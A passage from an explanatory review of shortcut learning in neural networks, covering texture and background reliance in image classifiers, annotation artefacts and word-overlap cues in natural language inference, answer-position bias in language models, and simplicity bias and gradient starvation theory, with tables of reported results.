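The network retrained on stylised images also performed better under noise, altered contrast and most other distortions, though not blur. The paper's subtitle attributes such benefits to increased shape bias, but the table only partly supports this. The network with the 81% shape bias detected objects no better than the ordinary one. Detection improved only when the researchers trained on stylised and ordinary images together, and the greater variety of the data could explain that.

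### Animals in unfamiliar places

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives an example from a commercial labelling service. The service identified a cow on an alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and no animal.

They then measured the problem with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take pictures when something warm or moving passes. The background at each camera hardly changes, so a network can easily learn it. The researchers trained a network on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken at those locations on other days and at nine new locations in the same region.

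| Input | Error at known locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The mix of species was similar at known and new locations, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. Cropping removes most of the scenery and cuts the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, which suggests that the scenery was part of the problem. Even with cropping, the error more than doubles at new locations. Some background remains inside the crop, and lighting, camera type and viewing angle also change from place to place. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of all these changes, not the effect of background alone. Researchers later used these pictures as a benchmark for remedies.

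### Objects and backgrounds taken apart

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the effect of the background by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They grouped the photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, so guessing would give 11% accuracy. The table shows results for three ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ordinary photographs, one on a larger set of ordinary photographs, and one on objects pasted onto random backgrounds.

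| Test image | Ordinary training | Larger ordinary set | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 86.0% | 96.3% | 73.2% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 73.8% | 89.9% | 71.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 53.6% | 75.6% | 71.5% |
| Object on a background from a fixed wrong class | 48.8% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| Object on black | 63.2% | 84.1% | 74.9% |
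| Background with the object's outline filled in black | 42.2% | 55.8% | 26.7% |
| Background with a black rectangle over the object | 32.9% | 34.0% | 15.3% |
| Background with the object covered by more background | 40.5% | 43.6% | 14.6% |

The best measure of reliance on background is the difference between the second and third rows. Both kinds of image have rough edges from cutting and pasting, but the background indicates the right class only in the second row. The difference is 20 points for the first network, 14 for the second and almost zero for the third. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet had a difference of 6 points. Xiao and colleagues tested whether its larger training set or its finer classes explained the smaller difference, and found that neither fully did.

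Xiao and colleagues also reported that the network with ordinary training needed the background to classify about 35% of the photographs correctly. They counted photographs that the network classified correctly in the original but incorrectly on a random background. Some of those errors probably come from the pasting, since accuracy fell from 86.0% to 73.8% even when the new background came from the right class. They also reported that 87.5% of objects could be misclassified because of their background, meaning that for each of those objects, at least one background in the collection led the network to predict the background's class. This is a worst case, and in unaltered photographs a misleading background caused only about 3% of the network's predictions.

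Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at guessing the class from the background alone, but a mismatched background misled them less. Using the background often helps. Training on random backgrounds removed this reliance but lowered accuracy on original photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on where people will use the network, as with the cows and camels.

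### Preference is not reliance

Xiao and colleagues measured reliance by changing one source of information and seeing how much accuracy fell. Cue-conflict images measure which of two contradictory cues a network follows. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the two measures can give different results. Suppose a network could recognise nearly every object from shape alone and nearly every object from texture alone, but always followed texture when they disagreed because texture was more conspicuous. Its shape bias would be 0%, yet removing texture would barely reduce its accuracy.

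Burgert and colleagues also object to the experiment's design. The elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat, which gives texture an advantage in a network that adds up evidence from across the image. The texture also contains colour and pieces of shape. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

Their own experiment used 800 ordinary photographs from the same 16 categories and weakened one cue at a time. Cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted overall shape. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. A filter that smooths fine detail but keeps edges weakened texture, and conversion to grey removed colour. Twenty people saw the same pictures briefly and chose from written category names. The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of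 accuracy on the originals. It includes an ordinary ResNet-50, another trained with a modern recipe, and two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across all of them. One transformer is from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
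| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. The 28% figure is hard to reconcile with a network that recognises only texture, because the pieces of a 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide and keep fine texture intact.

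However, the 6 × 6 shuffle was a stronger alteration than the smoothing filter. By the researchers' own measurements, the filter left about half of the texture, while the shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Removing all the texture might have reduced the networks' accuracy more, so we can't tell from the table how much more they rely on local shape than on texture. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, and some modern training recipes include similar alterations, which might have prepared those networks for the test. Comparisons within a column are more reliable because people and networks saw the same pictures. When texture was weakened, ordinary ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy, while people lost almost none.

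The features a network relies on also depend on its training data. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with the same recipe on several kinds of image. Compared with networks trained on ordinary photographs, those trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also question the formula for shape bias. A network that predicts the shape's class for 8% of the images and the texture's class for 2% has the same shape bias as one that scores 80% and 20%. Shape bias can therefore rise because a network has become worse at using texture. When they let ImageNet networks predict any of the 1,000 classes, instead of the 16 categories, the networks predicted the shape's class for 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture's class for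 21%.

The replacement test presents shape and texture separately. It uses ten categories that people recognise best by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten by texture, such as strawberries. A network scores 1 if it ranks the right class first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. This suggests that the network can use both cues about equally well, at least for categories chosen to make each cue easy to recognise. The test doesn't show which cue determines the network's answer when a photograph contains both.

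### What remains of the 2018 claim

It still holds that ordinary ImageNet networks mostly classify cue-conflict images by texture, while people mostly classify them by shape. The cue-conflict design may have exaggerated this difference, but networks and people also differed clearly in the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, which used neither style transfer nor icons.

The explanation that networks recognise objects mainly by texture has not held up. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues defined it as any pattern with the same statistics throughout, and some of their textures were pictures of many bottles or other objects side by side. Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape. But accuracy collapses after shuffling, which shows that the networks also need structure larger than fine surface detail.

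Burgert and colleagues direct much of their criticism at the idea that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture. The 2018 paper had already rejected that idea, having shown that changing the training data changed the bias. Both papers therefore support the view that a network's reliance on texture depends on how it was trained. It is less clear that a higher shape bias is beneficial. Burgert and colleagues cite later work in which stylised training images improved robustness independently of shape bias, and Kim and colleagues found that accurate networks tend to use both cues well.

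### Shape bias in vision-language models

CLIP learns to give an image and its caption similar representations. It can then classify a photograph, without further training, by comparing it with phrases that name the possible classes. Many chatbots that accept images pass them through CLIP or a similar network before a language model writes the answer.

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested chatbots of this kind from 2023 and 2024 on the cue-conflict images. CLIP alone had a shape bias of about 60%. The chatbots averaged 61.6% when they chose from a list of categories and 63.9% when they wrote a caption, well above ResNet-50's 22% but far below the human 96%. Adding a language model raised the shape bias of some image networks and lowered that of others. Changing only the prompt moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%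 with little effect on accuracy, so the image network must have passed both shape and texture cues to the language model.

These figures have the same weaknesses as cue-conflict images, but the newer tests gave results in the same direction. In an experiment by Burgert and colleagues, CLIP was the model closest to people, and they suggest this is because it was trained with language. Kim and colleagues also found that CLIP models rely more on shape than on texture. But they found the same for DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, so training with language can't be the only cause.

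### Whether CLIP relies on background

A model that prefers shape can still use the background. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) questioned CLIP's reputation for resisting spurious correlations. Researchers had usually built tests of this resistance around the mistakes of ImageNet networks, and a model trained on other data may make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues collected CounterAnimal, a new set of photographs of animals in common and unusual surroundings. *SwordBench* (2026) gives the example of polar bears on grass.

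CLIP models did much worse on the unusual photographs, whatever their architecture and training data, while the change had little effect on ImageNet networks. Wang and colleagues also found that larger models and better training data helped. Their caution about earlier tests also applies to their own comparison with ImageNet networks, because CounterAnimal was designed to expose CLIP's weaknesses. *From What to How* (2025), which used a different set of misleading images, found that CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than ordinary linear classifiers, and that larger CLIP models did better.

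As with the camera traps, the full drop in accuracy on CounterAnimal can't be attributed to reliance on background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that the gap between common and unusual photographs remained after the background was replaced with grey and the image was cropped to the animal, so the animals or the photographs must also differ in some other way.

Placing the same objects on many backgrounds avoids this problem. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) does so for 33 classes, and Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, do so for over 900. Bersch and colleagues removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes and inserted objects from other classes. They also measured how far the inserted object's class was from that of the original object. An ImageNet classifier's last layer has a list of weights $u_i$ for each class $i$,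 and classes that look alike to the classifier have similar weights. The distance between two classes is

$$D_{ij}=1-\frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert},$$

which they rescaled and averaged over ten classifiers.

Accuracy fell as this distance grew in all 35 models the researchers tested, including CLIP. It was 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the most distant backgrounds than on the closest. The trend remained after they accounted for the object's size and position and for differences between individual objects and backgrounds. For some backgrounds, mostly scenes related to people, accuracy instead rose with distance. The shape of the curve also changed when the researchers measured distance by the meanings of class names, so the steady decline applies to visual similarity as classifiers represent it.

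Six representative models still named the removed object's class for 13.3% of the backgrounds on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. The 13.3% may be slightly too high because Bersch and colleagues filled the holes with a neural network, under human supervision. Xiao and colleagues had avoided that method because such a network might, for example, fill a gap in a flower with an insect.

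Bersch and colleagues also examined what individual image patches indicated in one vision transformer. In some of the images the model misclassified, many patches still indicated the correct object. Using the patches to re-rank the candidate classes raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images the researchers had used to develop the method. At least some errors on unusual backgrounds therefore occur even though the model has detected the object.

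### Chatbots that accept images

Multimodal chatbots can miss an object that is out of place in a scene, or report an absent object because the scene suggests it. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, tested for both mistakes using photographs from an existing collection of everyday scenes. They used a language model to find objects that were unexpected given the rest of the scene, and CLIP to choose objects that would fit the scene but were absent. The 18 multimodal models they tested did significantly worse on questions about these objects.

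*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) started with questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. It used human and model judgements, together with artificial variants of the images, to select errors caused by spurious correlations. It identified 124 kinds and included 11 multiple-choice questions for each. The best of the 15 models tested answered 37.1% correctly. This shows that other models share GPT-4o's weaknesses, but it is not a general error rate, because the questions were chosen from known failures. Developers have since released much stronger models.

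In SpuriVerse, fine-tuning on artificial examples of spurious correlations raised accuracy to 78.4% and also improved performance on kinds of correlation that were not in the training examples. Stylized-ImageNet and random backgrounds each target one known shortcut, but the SpuriVerse result suggests that training on many different shortcuts can also help with unfamiliar ones.

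## Sentence pairs: answers from cue words

In text, a shortcut feature can be a single word. The best-studied examples come from natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". Researchers used NLI to measure language understanding because it seems to require comparing the sentences' meanings. In 2018, two groups found that a classifier could often give the right label from the hypothesis alone.

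### How the cues entered the data

The two largest data sets, SNLI and MultiNLI, contain about 550,000 and 425,000 sentence pairs. Researchers made them by showing premises to crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and asking for one hypothesis per label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that the workers often used the same methods. For entailment, they made the premise vaguer, turning a dog into an animal or an exact number into "at least three". For neutral hypotheses, they added a purpose or a cause. For contradictions, they used words such as "nobody", "never" and "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. Such traces of how people produced the data are called annotation artefacts.

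The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. The dog sentences above come from SNLI's guidelines for workers, and "outdoors" and "animal" became two of the strongest signs of entailment in the data. Length was a cue too. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured how strongly a word $w$ indicates a label $l$ by

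$$p(l\mid w)=\frac{\text{count}(w,l)}{\text{count}(w)}.$$

"Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference" reports that "Nobody" occurred 52 times in the SNLI hypotheses analysed, always in a contradiction, and that 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping" were in contradictions. Most words so closely tied to one label are rare, so a classifier needs many of them to do well.

### Classifiers that never receive the premise

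Both groups trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. Gururangan and colleagues used a simple program based only on which words and word pairs occur, and Poliak and colleagues used a neural network.

| | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common label | 34.3% | 35.4% |
| Hypothesis only, Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Hypothesis only, Poliak and colleagues | 69.0% | 55.5% |

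Poliak and colleagues tested a classifier that saw only the hypothesis on ten data sets, and on six it did better than always guessing the most common label. In one of these, a program had created the hypotheses by replacing words, and the false ones were more often ungrammatical. In another, the classifier could use knowledge of the world. "Experts were sentient" is likely to be true whatever the premise, and "The campaign was sentient" is likely to be false. Poliak and colleagues regard that as a different kind of bias, since a person could also answer this way.

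A classifier trained on only part of the input is called a partial-input baseline. Its success proves that the part contains information about the label, but not that a model with the full input relies on that information. Gururangan and colleagues looked for signs of this reliance by dividing the test sets into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that the model relied on cues in the hypothesis, but the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons.

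Changing the premise is a more direct test. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) took examples that a partial-input baseline had labelled correctly and edited the premise so that a different label became correct. Models trained on the full input could follow the change despite the strong cue in the unchanged hypothesis, so they had learned to use the premise even though their training data was full of artefacts.

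A baseline given only the hypothesis can fail even when the data contain cues. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that some simple patterns are visible only in the full input. One example is the number of words the two sentences share, which a classifier can't count from the hypothesis alone.

### HANS: the same words with a different meaning

Word overlap predicts entailment well in MultiNLI. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,419 training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurred in the premise, and 2,158 of them (89%) were entailments. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 had a negation only in the premise, such as the premise "I don't care" with the hypothesis "I care". A model could handle those 133 by using negation as a second cue, without working out who did what to whom.

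To find out whether models used overlap in this way, McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS. They wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. In half of the pairs the hypothesis follows from the premise, and in the other half it does not, although all its words appear there. Consider two premises for the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge":

- The judge was paid by the actor.
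- The actor was paid by the judge.

Both premises contain "actor", "paid" and "judge", so a rule based on word overlap predicts entailment for both. But "by" marks the person who pays, who is the actor in the first premise and the judge in the second. The hypothesis therefore follows only from the first premise, since it reverses the roles in the second.

McCoy and colleagues tested BERT, a Google language model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on MultiNLI, where it reached 84% accuracy. It was right on every HANS pair like the first one above and wrong on every pair like the second. The table gives its results for the three kinds of overlap in HANS, where guessing would give 50%.

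| How the hypothesis relates to the premise | Accuracy when it follows | Accuracy when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Same words, rearranged | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken string of words from the premise | 99% | 4% |
| A complete clause from the premise | 98% | 16% |

Accuracy this far below chance means BERT made a systematic mistake. HANS is also difficult for people, with crowd workers scoring 76% and linguists 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether or not the hypothesis followed from the premise, so overlap probably did not cause their errors.

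BERT could learn the distinction. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to the training data, its accuracy on every part of HANS rose to 100%. When they left some templates out of the added data, the improvement sometimes carried over to those templates. But in one case, the added data included passive premises whose hypotheses did not follow and none whose hypotheses did. BERT's accuracy on passives whose hypotheses did follow fell from 100% to 0%, apparently because it had learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means no entailment.

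### An argument task with the cues balanced

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) removed the cues from a test set instead of looking for examples where the cues give the wrong answer. The task gives a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are assumptions that connect the reason to a conclusion. In one example, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong warrant is that all other search engines do redirect to Google, which would support the opposite claim.

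Over 20 training runs, BERT's best accuracy was 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task, and its median was 71%. The strongest single cue was the word "not". In 64% of the examples in the full data set, exactly one of the two warrants contained "not", and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. Always picking the warrant with "not", and guessing in the other examples, would give an accuracy of only 57%, and about 52% on the test set. BERT must therefore have used other cues. Given only the two warrants, without the argument, it still reached 71% in its best run.

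Niven and Kao then added a copy of each example with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant the right one. Every warrant is now right once and wrong once, so any rule that uses only the warrants scores exactly 50%. BERT, trained without the negated claims, scored a median of 50% and a maximum of 53% on this test. This is stronger evidence than the warrants-only score because BERT received the whole argument. It does not show that BERT could never learn the task, since the original training set had only 1,210 examples.

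### Which tests newer models pass

People usually prompt newer language models with a description of the task instead of fine-tuning them on a data set, so the models have less opportunity to learn that data set's cues. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) compared the two approaches. Fine-tuned BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI and 52% on HANS, while prompted GPT-4o scored 91% and 82%. Fine-tuned BERT still failed in *UNMASK* (2026), where it averaged between 1% and 10% on the three kinds of HANS pair without entailment.

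Prompting alone does not explain the improvement, because some prompted models still score poorly. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prompted several older models with HANS pairs in which the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. GPT-4 scored 100%, 74% and 80% on the three kinds of pair, while Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters scored 42%, 6% and 1%.

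Irrelevant wording still affected GPT-4. Adding a true statement such as "and green is not red" to MultiNLI hypotheses should leave the label unchanged, but it lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 86% to 54%. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the negation. Another possibility is that the model sometimes answered "neutral" because the premise didn't mention colours.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models in November 2026 by deleting all the nouns from both sentences. People find many of the resulting pairs difficult or impossible to label. The study measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained:

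$$R=100\cdot\frac{\text{accuracy without nouns}-\text{chance}}{\text{original accuracy}-\text{chance}}.$$

A model that fell from 90% to 70%, where guessing gives 33%, would keep about 65% of its accuracy above chance. The comparison data set was ANLI, which has fewer simple cues because people wrote its hypotheses to fool strong models. The models might also have kept their accuracy on MultiNLI because they had memorised it. To rule out memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some hypotheses imitated MultiNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues.

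| Share of advantage kept without nouns | MultiNLI | ANLI | New, MultiNLI style | New, without cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% | 72% | 47% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | 75% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% | 73% | 54% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% | 54% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% | 60% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% | 53% | 49% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% | 52% | 37% |
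| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 38% | 50% | 42% |

Every model kept more on the new pairs in MultiNLI's style, which it could not have memorised, than on the new pairs without cues. The pattern reversed when the researchers deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not" and "never". GPT-4o kept 56% on the pairs in MultiNLI's style and 69% on those without cues, and the other six models tested this way changed in the same direction. This is good evidence that the models can use the old cue words, although some of the individual differences are small and a single volunteer checked most of the new pairs.

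As with partial-input baselines, a model that uses a cue when little else remains does not necessarily need it. On complete sentences without the cues, all eight models scored between 93% and 98%, at most five points below their scores on the pairs in MultiNLI's style. The models can therefore judge these sentences without the cues, though a high MultiNLI score alone does not prove that they can.

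### Option order and examples in the prompt

In multiple-choice questions, the position of an answer can also be a shortcut feature. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example in which Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, had to name the type of energy a radiator gives off. The model chose option A in all four orderings of the options, so it was right only when "heat" came first.

Stronger models are much less sensitive to the order of the answer options when a question has a clear answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Accuracy changed from 98.8% to 98.7% for GPT-5, from 97.9% to 98.0% for Claude Opus 4 and from 98.6% to 98.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Small models changed 25–30% of their answers, about as often from wrong to right as from right to wrong. This looks more like randomness than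 a preference for one position.

Position seems to matter more when no option is clearly right. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asked models to choose between policies listed in random order. On two-option questions about arms control, the GPT model chose the second option 62% of the time and Claude 55%, while Gemini showed no position bias. On another set of two-option questions, none of the three showed a significant position bias.

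Shuffling the options removes the effect of position but not cues in the options themselves. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models the answer options from legal questions without the questions, a partial-input baseline for multiple choice, and placed the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. Average accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of accuracy with the original order, so the models must have used something in the text of the right options.

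Language models can also add new cues to data, much as crowd workers did. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that when models write multiple-choice questions, Llama models tend to make A the right answer, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favour B, and almost all models use D too rarely. If the answer options aren't shuffled, a model trained or tested on such questions can use position as a cue.

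A prompt may also include a few solved examples, which can mislead a model. When Yuan and colleagues gave the largest Llama 2 model three random MultiNLI examples before each HANS pair, it answered "entailment" nearly every time. It was almost always right when the hypothesis followed from the premise, but its accuracy when the hypothesis did not follow fell from between 35% and 54% to below 4%. The model might have picked up the overlap rule or only a preference for one label. GPT-4's accuracy did not collapse in this way.

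These tests are easy to score wrongly. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), Gemma and Llama models often answered all the examples in the prompt again before answering the real question, so a program that read only the first line recorded an answer to one of the examples.

### Whether reasoning first helps

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before the answer, helps with some shortcuts. In the experiment with three examples, it raised the largest Llama 2 model's accuracy on HANS pairs without entailment from below 4% to between 38% and 66%. For GPT-4 without examples, it raised accuracy from 80% to 94% on pairs where the hypothesis was a complete clause from the premise, but lowered it from 74% to 61% where the hypothesis was another string of words from the premise. Chain-of-thought prompting also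 does not reliably remove a model's preference for an answer position, according to research summarised in *GYROval* (2026).

Developers train newer reasoning models to work through a problem before answering. Grok 4.7 was the only such model in the experiment with deleted nouns, and the only one of the eight models that kept nearly as much of its advantage on ANLI as on MultiNLI. But it also kept more of its advantage on new pairs with MultiNLI's cues than on new pairs without them, so it could still use the cues. One model tested on 400 examples per data set is not enough to show how reasoning models behave in general.

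Reasoning models may be better at ignoring whether a conclusion sounds true. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) asked models to judge arguments by their logical form, regardless of whether the conclusion was believable. The reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B was right 99.5% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason before answering, was right 69.8% of the time. These models differ in many other ways, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

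Formal logic can also be the wrong standard for judging a model's answers. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models, including some built from the same base model. The reasoning models did almost perfectly on valid arguments that people also accept, but much worse when formal logic and everyday judgement differed. For example, "You are obliged to tell the truth" formally implies "You are obliged to tell the truth or lie", but few people would accept the conclusion. Telling the models to use common sense only partly changed their answers. Whether such answers count as errors depends on which kind of inference the developer intended.

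A model may not use the steps it writes to produce its answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on artificial arithmetic problems of the form (a − b) × c, where the models had to write the result of the subtraction first. For some values of c, the model could often predict the final answer without that result. The simplest case is c = 0, where the answer is always 0. On these problems, the models relied less on the intermediate step throughout training, even though they had learned to write it.

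## Joined images: why training prefers the easier feature

In X-rays, photographs and sentence pairs, networks relied on one predictive feature when they could have used another. It is hard to find out why from natural data, because the features differ in many ways at once. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built a simpler test by joining two images, each of which alone determined the label.

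### A digit stacked on a photograph

The top half of each joined image was a handwritten digit from MNIST, and the bottom half was a photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class had a 0 above a car, and every image in the other had a 1 above a truck. A network could therefore learn to tell the classes apart by the digit, the vehicle or both.

Shah and colleagues trained four convolutional networks on 50,000 of these images. To test them, they replaced one half of each image at a time with the same half of a randomly chosen image, so that it no longer carried information about the label. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for guessing when the classes are the same size. The table gives the range over the four networks and three choices of digits and vehicles.

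| Test images | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 |
| Photograph randomised | 1.00 |
| Digit randomised | 0.50–0.54 |

The networks used only the digit. Their outputs hardly changed when the photograph did, so they were as confident about a 0 above a truck as about a 0 above a car. The vehicles were learnable, since GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

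Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. Researchers had often used it to explain why networks generalise well, but they had not defined "simple" precisely. For artificial data, Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by counting the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs. If all positive examples lie above zero on a feature and all negative ones below, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four. They made no such count for digits and vehicles, so calling the digit simpler rests on an analogy.

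On the artificial data, a network with one single-threshold feature and 249 banded features used only the single-threshold one. This bias towards the simple feature could lower accuracy even on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. When the simple feature allowed 95% accuracy and each of the seven-band features allowed 100%, small networks scored about 95%, but networks of the same sizes reached 100% once the researchers removed the simple feature. Changing the optimiser or adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, made no difference.

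Longer training does not seem to help either. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports that out-of-distribution accuracy on joined images rose early in training and then stopped improving. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that adding a term to the loss did reduce the bias on a ten-class version of the data.

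An easy feature can also be very small. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) changed one pixel in every CIFAR-10 training image, using the same position and colour for all images of a class. A ResNet-18 network trained on these images classified only 15.56% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 94.01% after normal training. When the researchers put the altered pixels into other photographs, the network's prediction matched the class assigned to the pixel 72.43% of the time.

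### Gradient starvation

Researchers have proposed several theories to explain this behaviour. The proofs cover linear classifiers, networks with one hidden layer and idealised networks of infinite width. For deep networks of ordinary size, such as ResNet-18, the evidence comes from experiments.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a process in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea into a theory of why networks miss predictive features.

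Write the label as $y=+1$ or $-1$ and the network's output as $f(x)$. The margin $m=y\,f(x)$ is positive when the answer is right and grows with the network's confidence. The logistic loss, the usual loss for two classes, and its derivative are

$$\ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m}),\qquad \frac{d\ell}{dm}=-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The derivative is −0.5 at a margin of 0 and −0.018 at a margin of 4, about 28 times smaller. It multiplies the example's contribution to the update of every parameter. Once the digit has raised the margin to 4, the example therefore also contributes about 28 times less to learning about the vehicle, even if the network has learned almost nothing about vehicles so far.

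Suppose a linear classifier has two perfectly predictive features, with values $10y$ and $y$, and both weights start at zero. The larger feature's weight grows ten times as fast, and the feature itself is ten times as large, so it contributes 100 times as much to the margin. When the margin reaches 4, the smaller feature accounts for only 0.04 of it. Trained alone for the same time, the smaller feature would have produced a margin of 0.27. If the larger feature reverses sign on new data, the margin becomes −3.92 and the prediction is wrong.

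Pezeshki and colleagues proved a more general result for extremely wide networks, whose outputs are almost linear functions of their parameters during training. In such networks, a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how training on one example changes the output for another. The proof covers two classes and two features whose learning is coupled because the same examples contain both. If $s_1$ is the strength of the stronger feature and $z_2^*$ is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then

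$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0.$$

Strengthening the stronger feature thus reduces what the network finally learns about the weaker one.

They also showed the effect with a small network trained to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points. When no straight line could separate the clouds, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a slight shift of the clouds made a straight line possible, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer, or adding dropout or weight decay (which penalises large weights), did not restore the curved boundary.

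Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}f(x)^2$ on the output for each example, where $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty discourages very large margins, so examples that the network already classifies correctly keep contributing to the gradient. With this penalty, the network learned the curved boundary again.

### Why a wide margin can favour the shortcut

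In the joined images, the digit was easy to learn and always predicted the label correctly. Networks also use shortcuts that sometimes predict the wrong label, even when the core feature is just as simple and always predicts the right one. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found two reasons for this in linear classifiers.

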